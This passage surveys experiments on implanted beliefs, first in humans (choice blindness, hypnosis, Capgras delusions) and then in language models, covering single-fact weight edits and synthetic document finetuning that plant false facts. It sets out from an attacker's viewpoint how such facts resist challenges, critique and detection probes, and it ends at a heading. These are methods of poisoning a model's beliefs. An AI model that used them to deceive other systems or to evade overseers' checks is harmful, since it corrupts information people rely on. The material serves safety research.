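If a friend asks Carla whether she is likely to panic in a crowd, she will therefore look for causes and may think of the mall. If the friend asks whether it would be bad to panic in a crowd, she will think about consequences and probably not about the mall. William and Claire McGuire (1991) also asked people to say whatever came to mind about possible events, such as a rise in ticket prices for university sports. More than 65% of the responses were possible causes or consequences of the event. The year Carla's family moved is neither a cause nor an effect of her getting lost, so this finding is some evidence that she will not think of it unprompted.

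Questions can make people add beliefs as well as adjust them. In *Effects of reporting beliefs in syllogistically related propositions* (1983), college students who had reported some of their beliefs later "recognised" logically related statements that nobody had shown them. This happened whether the unseen statement was a premise or a conclusion, and earlier exposure to its concepts did not fully explain the effect. This could help an attacker, because a victim who answers questions about a planted belief may come to think she also heard its consequences from someone. But she could equally fill in the consequences of an old belief that contradicts it.

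A challenge that fails to dislodge a belief may protect it. McGuire found in 1964 that people who had read an attack on one of their beliefs were better at resisting later attacks, including attacks that used different arguments. He thought the first attack had given them practice in arguing back. Wyer and Albarracin offer another explanation, that the attack exposed inconsistencies around the belief and people removed them, as in the Socratic effect. On that account, a half-hearted challenge would prompt Carla to make some of the attacker's repairs. But McGuire's participants were defending beliefs they already held, and a new belief with less support might not survive the first attack.

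### Careful thought, and the beliefs that carry an attitude

A change might spread further in someone who thinks hard about it. Bustos, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Extended Persuasion*, tested this with attitudes (likes and dislikes), which psychologists often study alongside beliefs. In their first study, 213 undergraduates listed up to seven points about the Mediterranean diet, either all good or all bad. They then rated the diet and, in what they took to be a separate study, overweight people. Overall, the correlation between the two ratings was close to zero (−0.07). Among students who had listed many points, those who liked the diet more tended to view overweight people less favourably, but there was no reliable link among students who had listed few.

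The second study recruited 157 people online. They memorised either a three-digit number or an eleven-digit one, which was meant to leave them less attention to spare, and read a message for or against coffee. On a nine-point scale, readers of the favourable message rated coffee 7.66 on average, and readers of the hostile one rated it 6.62. Their ratings of chocolate moved in the same direction, but by less. Each additional point for coffee went with an additional 0.68 points for chocolate among people who memorised the short number, and 0.33 among those who memorised the long one.

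These differences between careful and less careful thinkers are small by the usual standards (f² = 0.026 in the first study and 0.043 in the second). They are also only indirect evidence that careful thought makes a change spread. If it does, the message about coffee should have moved opinions of chocolate more among the people who could concentrate on the message. Bustos and colleagues tested this in both studies and found no significant difference. They did find that careful thinkers' attitudes were more closely connected, but some of that connection may be older than the experiment, since many people who like coffee have always liked chocolate.

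Another problem with treating the chocolate result as spread is that readers could have applied one of the arguments against coffee directly to chocolate, without relying on their opinion of coffee. The argument was that caffeine is a drug that produces dependence, and chocolate contains caffeine too. Any experiment that changes a belief by giving reasons has this weakness. A surgeon who writes a belief into Tom's brain gives him no reasons to apply elsewhere, so persuasion experiments may well overstate how far a surgically planted belief would spread.

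*When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) examines which belief one has to change to move an attitude. The researchers used language models to identify an attitude each participant held strongly and the belief the participant described as central to it, the *focal* belief. A *distal* belief was one relevant to the attitude that the participant had not mentioned. Participants were then randomly assigned to read a factual argument against their focal belief, one against a distal belief, or an irrelevant text. An earlier related study, *Confronting core issues*, similarly used GPT-3 to write attitude questions and arguments for each participant.

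In two large online samples, both kinds of argument weakened the belief they targeted, and the effect lasted at least a week. But the arguments against focal beliefs changed the attitude more, and the change lasted longer. So people can give up a belief that is relevant to an attitude and keep much of the attitude, because they hold it mainly for other reasons. If Carla dislikes malls because of the parking, persuading her that she once got lost in one, or later talking her out of that belief, may do little to change her dislike.

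The participants themselves said which belief was central. It is somewhat surprising that their answers were so informative, because people are often bad at knowing their own reasons, and the experiments on choice blindness show how bad they can be.

### Defending an answer one never gave

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected photograph instead.

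Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these trials. Including those who later voiced a suspicion raises the figure to at most 26%. The rest explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers found these explanations about as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson and Hall call this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

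It is easy to be wrong about a face seen for a few seconds, and most people have no stake in which one they picked, so the group next tested opinions that people are supposed to care about. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with twelve moral statements. The survey form secretly reversed the meaning of two statements before participants turned back to read their answers aloud. Someone who had agreed that the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism now appeared to have agreed that it should be forbidden. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

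Hall, Strandberg and colleagues repeated the trick before a Swedish general election (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). They altered people's answers on issues that divided the left and right coalitions so that each person seemed to belong to the other camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. The experimenters then added up the answers in front of the participants, 92% of whom accepted the false total. When asked again how they would vote, 48% were willing to consider switching coalition, whereas opinion polls at the time put the share of voters open to switching at 10% at most.

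Here the change spread a long way, from a few false answers to a vote. But the experimenters had done the inference for their participants by adding up the score and asking about the vote straight afterwards, much as a Socratic questionnaire puts premises next to their conclusion. The result also may not hold elsewhere. Rieznik and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found choice blindness in Argentina but no change in how people intended to vote. Their participants were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some of the old opinion had evidently survived.

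*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg et al., 2018) reports two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants. Some participants only had to confirm the altered answers, and others also had to give arguments for them. In the first experiment, participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues a week later, their opinions had still shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments. People with better analytical skills corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

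Some participants probably noticed more than they admitted and went along with the experimenter out of politeness, but that does not explain why participants' opinions were different a week later. Those who objected did not usually suspect foul play. In the survey experiments, people who corrected an answer tended to assume that they had misread the question or marked the wrong number.

### Beliefs that survive plain contradiction

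In choice blindness, an answer on a page conflicts with a memory a few minutes old. Some other beliefs survive even when the believer can see the conflict. In *Hypnotic Sex Change*, William Noble and Kevin McConkey (1995) suggested to hypnotised people that they had changed sex. They then challenged the belief by asking what the participants would say to a doctor who had examined them and disagreed, and then by showing them their own image on a screen. The most hypnotisable participants were the most likely to keep believing the suggestion through both challenges.

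Amanda Barnier and colleagues (2008), in *Developing Hypnotic Analogues of Clinical Delusions*, used a hypnotic suggestion to make people see a stranger in the mirror. Many of the highly hypnotisable participants did, and described how the stranger's looks differed from their own. When questioned, they tended to maintain that they were seeing a stranger.

Hypnosis is closer to Dennett's surgeon than any argument about coffee is, because the hypnotist gives the participant a belief without evidence, and the participant's other beliefs immediately contradict it. The participant then makes the surrounding repairs. But researchers select these participants because they respond unusually well to suggestion, and the belief normally ends when the hypnotist cancels it. It is also hard to tell how much participants believe and how much they are playing along, so researchers often add a group who only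 pretend to be hypnotised, to see what pretending alone would produce.

People with clinical delusions really believe them. Some patients have a *monothematic* delusion, which concerns a single subject, and reason fairly normally about others. In *Capgras Syndrome* (1979), Michael Alexander, Donald Stuss and Frank Benson describe a man who, after a serious head injury, maintained that a nearly identical family had replaced his own. When the interviewer asked what he would think if somebody else told him such a story, he said he would find it extremely hard to believe. He kept his belief even though he could see how badly it fitted everything else he knew about families.

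The inconsistency between this man's delusion and his other beliefs was blatant in Hoek's terms, yet he had neither repaired it nor given up the delusion. He is a counterexample to the idea that a belief that flatly contradicts the rest must either spread or disappear.

Max Coltheart and colleagues defend a two-factor theory of delusions. One impairment suggests the strange idea (for example, because a familiar face no longer feels familiar), and the delusion survives because a second impairs the patient's ability to reject it. A surgeon could in principle imitate this by damaging Tom's judgement instead of repairing his beliefs. But patients with such delusions usually convince nobody. Tom would be easy to tell from an honest believer, so the attacker would fail at indistinguishability however long the belief lasted.

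Other patients do produce explanations. For *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti* (1964), the psychologist Milton Rokeach brought together three men in a Michigan hospital who each believed that he was Christ. They met regularly for about two years, and none of them gave up his identity because of the other two. One decided that the others were not alive and that machines inside them did the talking. Another said that the others must be insane because they were patients in a mental hospital, though he was a patient there too. Each explanation is a cover story, like the father's shame in Tom's case.

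### Repairs that the victim makes for nothing

In these experiments, changing one belief has only a weak effect on related beliefs, so the attacker has to change by hand every old conclusion that somebody is likely to bring up. But this weak spread also protects the planted belief. If the change spread to Carla's belief about the year of the move, she might resolve the conflict by dropping the mall story.

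Confabulation also reduces how much an attacker must change. Dennett's imagined patient who invents a brother called Alfonso is an extreme case, but the people who praised the wrong woman's earrings confabulated within seconds too. The attacker had to plant only one false belief, "this is the face I chose", and the victims supplied the reasons. In some respects these were better than any the attacker could have written, because a victim makes up reasons from her own tastes and memories. They will usually fit whatever she can recall at the time, and the attacker does not need to know what that is. Strandberg's results suggest that making up reasons also strengthens the belief.

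But the attacker doesn't choose what the victim invents. Suppose Tom, asked about his half-brother, decides that they met at their grandmother's funeral. This sounds natural and avoids the question of why they have never met, but it contradicts what his aunt remembers about who came, and she can say so. An attacker who had planted a vague memory of the meeting would have avoided this contradiction.

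The details people invent to support a planted belief also vary. If an attacker makes Tom and his cousin believe in the same half-brother, both may fill the gaps fluently but give the half-brother different jobs. If Tom tells the story twice, months apart, he may invent different details each time. Letting the victim fill the gaps therefore suits an attacker who wants the victim to assert the belief, or to be comfortable acting on it, better than one who expects a careful examiner to compare answers.

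### How close these cases come to a planted belief

Most of this evidence concerns changes much milder than the surgeon's. A person can like coffee and dislike chocolate without contradiction, so changing one opinion and not the other isn't a mistake. A week-old shift in someone's view on email surveillance doesn't clash with anything as firm as Tom's knowledge that he grew up alone. The fact that 69% of people accepted a reversed moral opinion therefore doesn't imply that a similar share would accept a planted belief that they have a brother.

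Choice blindness is the most useful of these cases because it involves a planted belief in the strict sense. The victim believes "I gave this answer", which is false because somebody tampered with the form, and her political opinion changes as a result. The experiments therefore show a short chain from a planted belief to further beliefs that the victim works out and defends. In Strandberg's experiments, the planted belief still had an effect a week later. The experiments do not show how long such a chain can get, or whether it would hold if the victim had told all her friends the opposite for years.

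Persuasion experiments probably set an upper limit on how much other beliefs will change to fit a planted one, since a persuasive message supplies reasons and reminders that an implanted sentence lacks. They provide little evidence about whether the victim will keep the belief, because persuaded people have been given grounds for it. The hypnotic and clinical cases, in which people lack good grounds, show that a belief can last despite plain conflict, but only in unusual minds or under unusual conditions.

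None of these methods lets an experimenter change one stored belief in a healthy person without changing anything else. Even the card trick changes what the participant sees, and a person can take part only once before she knows what to look for.

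## Planting a false fact in a language model, and how deep it goes

Language models come much closer to allowing that experiment. A researcher can replace a fact the model has learned with a false one and list in advance what should follow from the change. She can then ask about each consequence in a fresh conversation, so that earlier questions don't affect the answer, and put the same questions to an unaltered copy. A psychologist can't do this with Carla, because Carla remembers earlier questions and there is no copy of her who hasn't read the booklet.

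Researchers change what a model has stored in two main ways. A *single-fact edit* alters the weights directly, replacing one stored association with another. *Synthetic document finetuning* trains the model on generated documents, usually thousands of them. An edit is like the surgeon writing one sentence into Tom's brain, while document training is more like moving Tom to a town where the newspaper, the neighbours and the parish records all mention his brother.

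### What single-fact edits fail to carry over

Many editing methods treat part of a language model as a lookup table. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, explain this with the fact that Google developed the Chrome browser, which an editor wants to change to Apple. When the model reads "Chrome", it computes a list of numbers k, the *key*, which represents the browser. A grid of weights W turns the key into a second list, the *value* v, which represents "developed by Google", so that Wk = v. The editor finds a new value v\* that makes the model answer "Apple", then adds a correction Δ to the weights such that

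(W + Δ)k ≈ v\*.

This changes what the model retrieves for Chrome, but the equation has no term for the new fact's implications. If Apple developed Chrome, it has developed at least two browsers, since it also makes Safari. A question about Apple's browsers produces a different key, so the correction may not affect the answer.

Newer methods focus on protecting unrelated facts. AlphaEdit limits Δ to changes that have no effect on a large sample of other keys, and Park and colleagues also narrow k and v\* to the features that matter for the edit. These methods reduce damage to unrelated facts, but they don't by themselves make the model update the facts that follow from the edited one.

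Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits, a test of how an edit affects related facts. They define an edit's *severity* as the number of other facts that have to change with it, which is in effect the number of repairs it requires. Giving the musician Prince an extra sibling is a mild edit, while moving Rome from Italy to France is severe because it also changes the Colosseum's country and the language people speak in the city, among many other facts.

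They use Prince, with an invented brother called Nicholas Carminowe, to illustrate six kinds of question:

- Logic: is Prince now Carminowe's sibling?
- Facts about the new object: do the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's?
- Facts that lead to the subject: is Carminowe a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince?
- Other names: does Prince Roger Nelson have this brother too?
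- Preservation: is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sister?
- Specificity: does Prince still have the same mother?

The test covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 questions per edit. Every question is within two steps of the edited fact. Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits, and only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit.

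Three editing methods, tested on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, averaged between 38% and 66% correct. Stating the new fact in the prompt did better. Edits nearly always carried over to the subject's other names, but did much worse on logic questions. With the ROME method, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logic questions right for random subjects and only 5.5% for popular ones. This is likely because more facts depend on a popular subject, so an attacker who wants to change something well known has more related facts to repair.

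Cohen and colleagues also read 200 wrong answers from each of three models after ROME edits. Depending on the model, only 20.5% to 27% were the model's old answer. The rest were replies like "unknown", wrong names or unrelated text. Carla's belief about the year of the move stays as it was if the attacker ignores it, but when asked about consequences the edit had neglected, these models often gave answers that fitted neither the old fact nor the new one. An examiner could notice such answers without knowing what the attacker had planted.

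These were small models by later standards, and ROME did better on larger ones. By 2024, RippleEdits was the most widely used test of its kind, according to *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024). It is still hard to tell how far newer methods have closed the gap. Park and colleagues use the field's three standard measures, which test whether an edit worked, whether it survives rewording, and whether it left other facts alone, but not whether the model accepts the edit's consequences. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports RippleEdits scores for 100 edits about popular subjects, but it scores only the edits that worked, which numbered from 18 to 99 depending on the model and method. It warns against comparing scores from such different subsets.

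### Documents from a world where the fact is true

Slocum and colleagues compared AlphaEdit with document training on 24 false facts, planting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four grades of plausibility. Nine were *egregious*, such as the claims that gravity follows an inverse cube law and that Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall. Five were *subtle* technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Five concerned events from before the model's training data ended, and five concerned later events, so the model had stored nothing about them.

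For each false fact, they started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. One subtle false fact is that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Its description includes a discoverer called Elena Marconi, an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans that explain the effect, and a hedge fund that used it to improve its predictions by 23%. A language model then planned many types of document and wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). The documents for each fact totalled about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model.

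Much of this description deals in advance with problems the false fact would cause. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, someone may ask whether a year is still the same length. Slocum and colleagues point out that the description can settle such questions once, so that the documents don't give conflicting answers. The details about Marconi and the brain scans also explain how people came to know about the Fibonacci effect. Dennett's Tom had no such explanation when his friend asked about his brother.

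The attacker does much less than a surgeon who goes through everything Tom has stored. Nobody lists what Llama has learned about markets or concrete, or deletes the beliefs that conflict with the description. The training has to change whatever the documents don't cover, or the attacker has to leave it as it is.

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models used the planted facts. For the false fact that cakes should be baked at 450°F, some questions set a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven. Others asked about a direct consequence, such as safety rules in bakery kitchens, or asked for a rough estimate of something several steps removed, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. They used another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to judge whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one.

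Document training passed all three kinds of test for most facts, although the models used egregious facts less in practical tasks. AlphaEdit largely failed. In one task, the models estimated the yearly tuition income of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with finance. The document-trained model estimated about $66 million and cited the invented brain scans as a reason for student demand. The model edited with AlphaEdit estimated $23.4 million and cited nothing from the false world. These are single answers, and two runs of the same model might differ a good deal, but a model is very unlikely to mention the brain scans by chance.

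Some tasks included hints. In one, the model had to improve a trading program and was told that retail traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels. A model could follow that hint without believing anything about Fibonacci, and real traders do use Fibonacci levels. The judge's instructions therefore required specific details that the model couldn't have inferred from the task.

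The edits failed even though Slocum and colleagues split each description into single-sentence claims and applied every claim as an edit. Using more edits per claim brought no consistent improvement. The model could not link a short claim, such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%", to the rest of the story. With a longer claim, the method tied the new answer to the surrounding words as well as to the subject. The count of repairs for Tom's brother assumed that Tom would put together whatever the surgeon wrote, but in these models a list of correct repairs did not produce a coherent belief.

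### What makes the documents work

The effort that document training takes depends partly on what the documents have to be like. Slocum and colleagues began with documents that contradicted the description in places, mentioned the fact only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the content more directly both helped a great deal. Making the documents more realistic helped much less, and whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. An attacker training a model therefore needs consistent documents but doesn't have to make them convincing, as they might for a human reader like Carla, who might well ask who sent the booklet.

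In one experiment, every model was trained on 40,000 documents, but the number of different prompts used to generate them varied. At the low end, the documents only paraphrased the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as those trained on varied documents on questions about the fact itself, but much worse on questions about its consequences.

Slocum and colleagues conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with the rest of its knowledge. Another possible explanation is that 40,000 varied documents state more of the fact's consequences, so the attacker has made more repairs without counting them. If the model does the integrating, it makes further repairs without any extra work by the attacker, as when Tom invents his brother's job. If the documents do it, the attacker still has to cover each area that an examiner might ask about,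 although a language model can easily write the documents.

Some of the spread clearly comes from the model. All the documents were in English, yet the models gave the planted answer just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. But carrying a fact into another language is easy, and stronger evidence would be the planted fact affecting an estimate in a field that no document mentions.

The number of documents needed depends on the fact. Models usually began to give the false answer after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For the more plausible facts, repeating a small set of documents worked as well as generating a large one. Egregious facts needed the large set. One of these was that programmers commonly write an "ignore below" comment that makes reviewers skip the code underneath. Repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the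 same amount of training, reduced the share of answers consistent with this claim from 80% to 50%.

An attacker can partly predict how well a false fact will take hold. Slocum and colleagues measured how probable the unaltered model found the false answer on multiple-choice questions, and this accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most tests. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from one to ten, predicted success less well. As with Tom's half-brother, the choice of belief affects how hard the attacker's task is before any repair begins.

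### Challenging the planted fact

Stating a false fact in the prompt can also make a model use it, but the model tends to abandon the fact when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger found that even with their special training, models gave up facts from a prompt more easily than facts from documents. Slocum and colleagues therefore challenged their models in several ways.

Telling a model that someone had just finetuned it on something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles, only slightly lowered its belief in facts planted by training on documents. One planted claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment in August 2022 removing abortion protections from the state constitution, when they actually rejected it. Despite the warning, the document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The edited model gave the true result.

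In another test, the researchers showed the model a passage that agreed with the planted fact and asked what was false in it. With the Kansas passage, the model objected to a minor detail of a six-week abortion ban and repeated the false result. Models trained on egregious false facts often found the falsehood, and did so somewhat more often when the researchers attributed the passage to another model.

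In the debates, a second language model argued against the planted fact for four turns. Document-trained models mostly kept to the fact and argued back with details from the description. The Kansas model, for example, attributed the narrow result to unexpectedly high turnout in conservative rural counties, a detail from the description. This defence takes the attacker little work, because one paragraph of background can supply answers to many objections.

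The Kansas debate was not a hard test, because the opponent mostly argued that so close a vote could not have changed the law so quickly, and those two things don't contradict each other. In a separate experiment, Slocum and colleagues looked for real facts that did contradict the planted ones and confronted the models with them. The models still didn't give up the planted beliefs. They often replied that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding" and kept both beliefs. Carla might do the same if a friend pointed out the year of the move.

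Outside evidence was more effective. When a fictional web search returned a detailed account of the truth, belief in the planted fact fell substantially. But when the search returned the false account instead, an unaltered model moved towards the falsehood by a similar amount for most kinds of fact. The models accepted whatever the search returned, so the result is little evidence of how weakly they held the planted facts. An attacker would therefore find it hard to keep a model deceived if it can look things up, however thorough the training was.

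### What the internal states show

A *probe* is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained one on 200 ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the planted facts. For all but the most egregious planted facts, the probe tended to classify the planted statement as true and the original fact as false. The attacker therefore didn't need a separate step to remove the belief that the planted one most directly contradicted.

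They also tried a probe designed to catch planted facts. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained the probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. They included planted true facts so that the probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising recent training.

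The table gives the results for document training by grade. The critique column covers the false-passage test, which used the larger model.

| Grade of fact | Example | Critique of a false passage | Probe designed to catch planted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | The US dropped its April 2025 tariffs before they took effect | Model usually misses the falsehood | Misses all of them |
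| Before it ends | Kansas voters removed abortion protections | Model usually misses the falsehood | Misses three of five |
| Subtle | Roman concrete absorbs methane | Model usually misses the falsehood | Detects them |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Model often finds the falsehood | Detects them |

Only the most plausible planted facts came close to being indistinguishable from genuine knowledge, and they also conflict least with other facts. An inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with a great deal. Under it, a planet nudged slightly off a circular orbit would spiral into the Sun or away from it, which is hard to reconcile with the Earth still being here. A description several paragraphs long could not make the rest of physics consistent with the law.

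When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the planted fact, probably because the synthetic documents use words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text does. If so, repairing every conflict with the models' other beliefs would not have hidden the planted fact, because the models would still have learned from the documents' wording that it was surprising.

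### Whether a better thinker would find it out

These models might have kept their planted facts only because they reasoned poorly about them. Llama was trained on many recipes that bake cakes at 350°F. A more capable model could consider why those recipes all contradict its belief, notice that the documents behind the belief sound alike, and conclude that someone had tampered with it. A fast, patient reasoner should also find a conflict sooner than Tom would.

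Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They planted six facts, two from each grade except the one for events after the training data ends. They prompted the model to think critically and look for contradictions, and varied the length of its reasoning, for example by asking for up to 30 steps or by fixing the number of tokens. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. On the cake question, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually to the truth for egregious facts and to the falsehood for more plausible ones.

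Larger models were no more resistant either. Across several model families with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the planted facts stayed level or rose with size. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from a small amount of training. If that is right, greater capability helps the attacker as well as the model, at least until the model uses it to examine its own beliefs.

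The researchers trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing synthetic document finetuning before planting the facts, but this gave them no protection. They also put a notice at the top of each document used to plant the facts, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened only the egregious facts. The models readily recognised such documents as false when asked, but evidently they either did not use that ability during training or learned the content despite it.

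The planting failed in one case, when the researchers trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. Once they removed the instruction for the test, the models no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A future model that treated suspicious training documents as a role to play might be similarly hard to deceive, though nobody has shown that a model would do this unprompted.

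The evidence on longer thinking is limited. Slocum and colleagues stopped at about 1,200 tokens, or some 900 words, because Qwen only repeated itself beyond that. More time might still help a model that could make use of it. They suspect that current training gives models no incentive to criticise their own firm beliefs. They think later training might change that, but it might not, since the skill is of little use for most tasks.

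Most of the tests also planted one fact at a time, so the model had no other planted facts to compare it with. If an attacker planted hundreds, the model might detect that they all shared an eager style and the same kind of invented expert. The test that planted 20 false and 20 true facts together measured what a probe could detect, not whether the model itself could detect this pattern.

So the objection is still open for models that reason much longer and better than Qwen3-32B. The search experiment suggests that such a model would be more likely to reject the planted fact if it could also check facts itself. It can find by reasoning alone that two of its beliefs conflict, but it may have no way to tell which one was planted.

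### Whether these tests measure belief

A model might give answers that match a planted fact because it is only pretending to believe it. Slocum and colleagues checked this by telling an unaltered model to pretend that a false fact was true. It scored well on direct and multiple-choice questions about the fact, so neither test can separate believing from pretending. The pretending model did much worse when told to scrutinise its reasoning, while document-trained models mostly kept to the planted fact.

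They also devised situations in which acting on the false fact would cause real harm. Models are trained not to cause harm, so one that was only pretending to believe the fact should stop. On subtle facts and on events from before the training data ended, the pretending model abandoned the false fact far more often than the document-trained models did. This is better evidence of belief, but only if the model takes the harm seriously. A model that took the whole conversation for fiction could keep pretending, since no one would be hurt.

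For direct questions, the judge set aside ambiguous answers. If 40 answers out of 100 fitted the false fact, 10 fitted the truth and 50 were unclear, the model would score 80%. For questions about consequences, an answer that doesn't mention an unusual false fact generally counts as agreeing with the truth, which tends to lower the score. If a model scores high on direct questions and lower on consequences, the difference may therefore be due as much to the scoring rules as to the model.

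Probes don't need a judge, but their results can be hard to interpret. Slocum and colleagues found that their specially designed probe had picked up features for false statements, as expected, but also for hypothetical scenarios and for how ordinary something sounds. If a probe detects a planted fact, the model might disbelieve it, or might only have learned it from documents written in an excited tone. A miss is ambiguous too, because *what happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training generally makes true and false statements harder to separate inside the model. This is less of a worry here because the probe was highly accurate on facts nobody had planted.

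*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that planting a belief does not avoid the problem of finding out what a model believes. To check whether the planting worked, researchers have to use the same methods they would use on a belief learned in ordinary training. Those methods are in doubt in both cases because the model may be playing a role, or its answer may change with the context. The paper adds that how much an answer varies with context probably depends mostly on what the belief is about, not on how the model learned it.

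The model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems rejected it in a critique, so its answer changed with the context. On Elga and Rayo's account of fragmented minds, the question of whether this model believes the law need not have a single answer. The model can access one piece of information when solving problems and another when looking for errors, much like their witness with the line-up and the police artist. Getting the model to use the law in problems is enough for an attacker who only wants it to get its physics homework wrong. An attacker who expects someone to ask the model to check that homework would also have to stop it from rejecting the law during the check.

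## What a planted fact leaves unchanged or damages elsewhere in a model

Most of the tests so far covered beliefs close to the planted fact and the consequences that the attacker's documents described. Among more distant beliefs, planting a fact can leave some unchanged that should have changed with it. It can also change unrelated beliefs, because the training alters the same weights that store everything else the model has learned.

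### Neighbouring beliefs in two small models

A small study directly measured how planting a false fact changed related beliefs in two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. It used document training to plant three egregious falsehoods, one at a time: that bakers should put frozen butter in cake batter, that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024, and that the answer to a sum depends on where you work it out. For each falsehood, the study used 20 statements that the falsehood would make more likely, the negations of those statements, and 20 unrelated statements. For example, a new dwarf planet makes it more likely that schools updated their science curriculum in 2025, but has no bearing on whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. A probe of the model's internal activity gave each statement a probability before and after the training. The table shows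 the average changes.

| Planted fact | Model | The fact itself | Statements it makes more likely | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen butter | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Frozen butter | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Sums depend on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Sums depend on location | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

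Neighbours should have moved more if they were more strongly tied to the fact. By Wyer's formula, confidence in a consequence should rise by the increase in confidence in the fact multiplied by the difference the fact makes to the consequence's probability. The larger model's confidence in the dwarf planet rose by only 0.09. Even if the discovery made a new curriculum 0.3 more likely, the expected rise is under 0.03, so that result is not very informative. The frozen butter is a clearer failure. If the fact made its consequences 0.5 more likely, the larger model's confidence in them should have risen by 0.19, but it did not rise at all.

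In the smaller model, related beliefs mostly shifted in the expected direction, but so did some unrelated beliefs that should not have changed. In the larger model, the unrelated beliefs stayed fairly steady. An attacker would therefore have to correct unrelated beliefs in the smaller model and plant some consequences separately in the larger one. However, two models are weak evidence about the effect of size, and the probe is imprecise, since it rated the dwarf planet claim as probably true in both models before they were given any of the documents.

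### Facts a model can state but not use

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) found a similar limit for beliefs about social questions. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on direct questions about these subjects but not on tangentially related ones, and the models did later tasks the same way as before.

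In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) studied the gap between stating a fact and using it. They trained nearly 700 versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 models on sets of 20 to 4,000 facts, many of them about invented people and things. One was that a diplomat named Brenton Browder met 107 Australian parliamentarians during his term. A direct question about this fact is how many parliamentarians Browder met. A reasoning problem is how many a diplomat from a mid-sized trade alliance could expect to meet in four years, which requires the model to recall Browder without being given his name.

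The models were generally poor at the reasoning problems, even when they could state the facts when asked. Zhao and colleagues kept only problems that a model solved five times out of five with the facts in its prompt, so the problems were not too hard. Training on worked examples of such reasoning helped most, but it made the models worse at direct questions.

Zhao and colleagues blame two known weaknesses of language models. A model may be unable to recall a fact on its own if it learned the fact in the middle of a long document. And a model that has learned "A is B" often can't produce "B is A". For example, if it has learned that Tom's half-brother is the mayor of Cleveland, it may not be able to say who the mayor of Cleveland is, even though the answer follows in one step. Zhao and colleagues took care that the invented facts did not conflict with anything the models knew, so removing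 conflicting beliefs would not have helped. An attacker would also have to plant the missing consequences.

These models were trained on only about 10,000 characters per fact, or perhaps 2,500 tokens. Slocum and colleagues used some 20 million tokens per fact, about eight thousand times as many, and their models did use planted facts in estimates several steps away. Zhao and colleagues themselves expect different trends with much more data. But more documents may not be enough to make a planted world coherent. Sutradhar and Roger trained single-fact models on 10,000 documents each, and mention that most of these models could not support a consistent wider story around their fact.

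### A planted belief that did not steer later training

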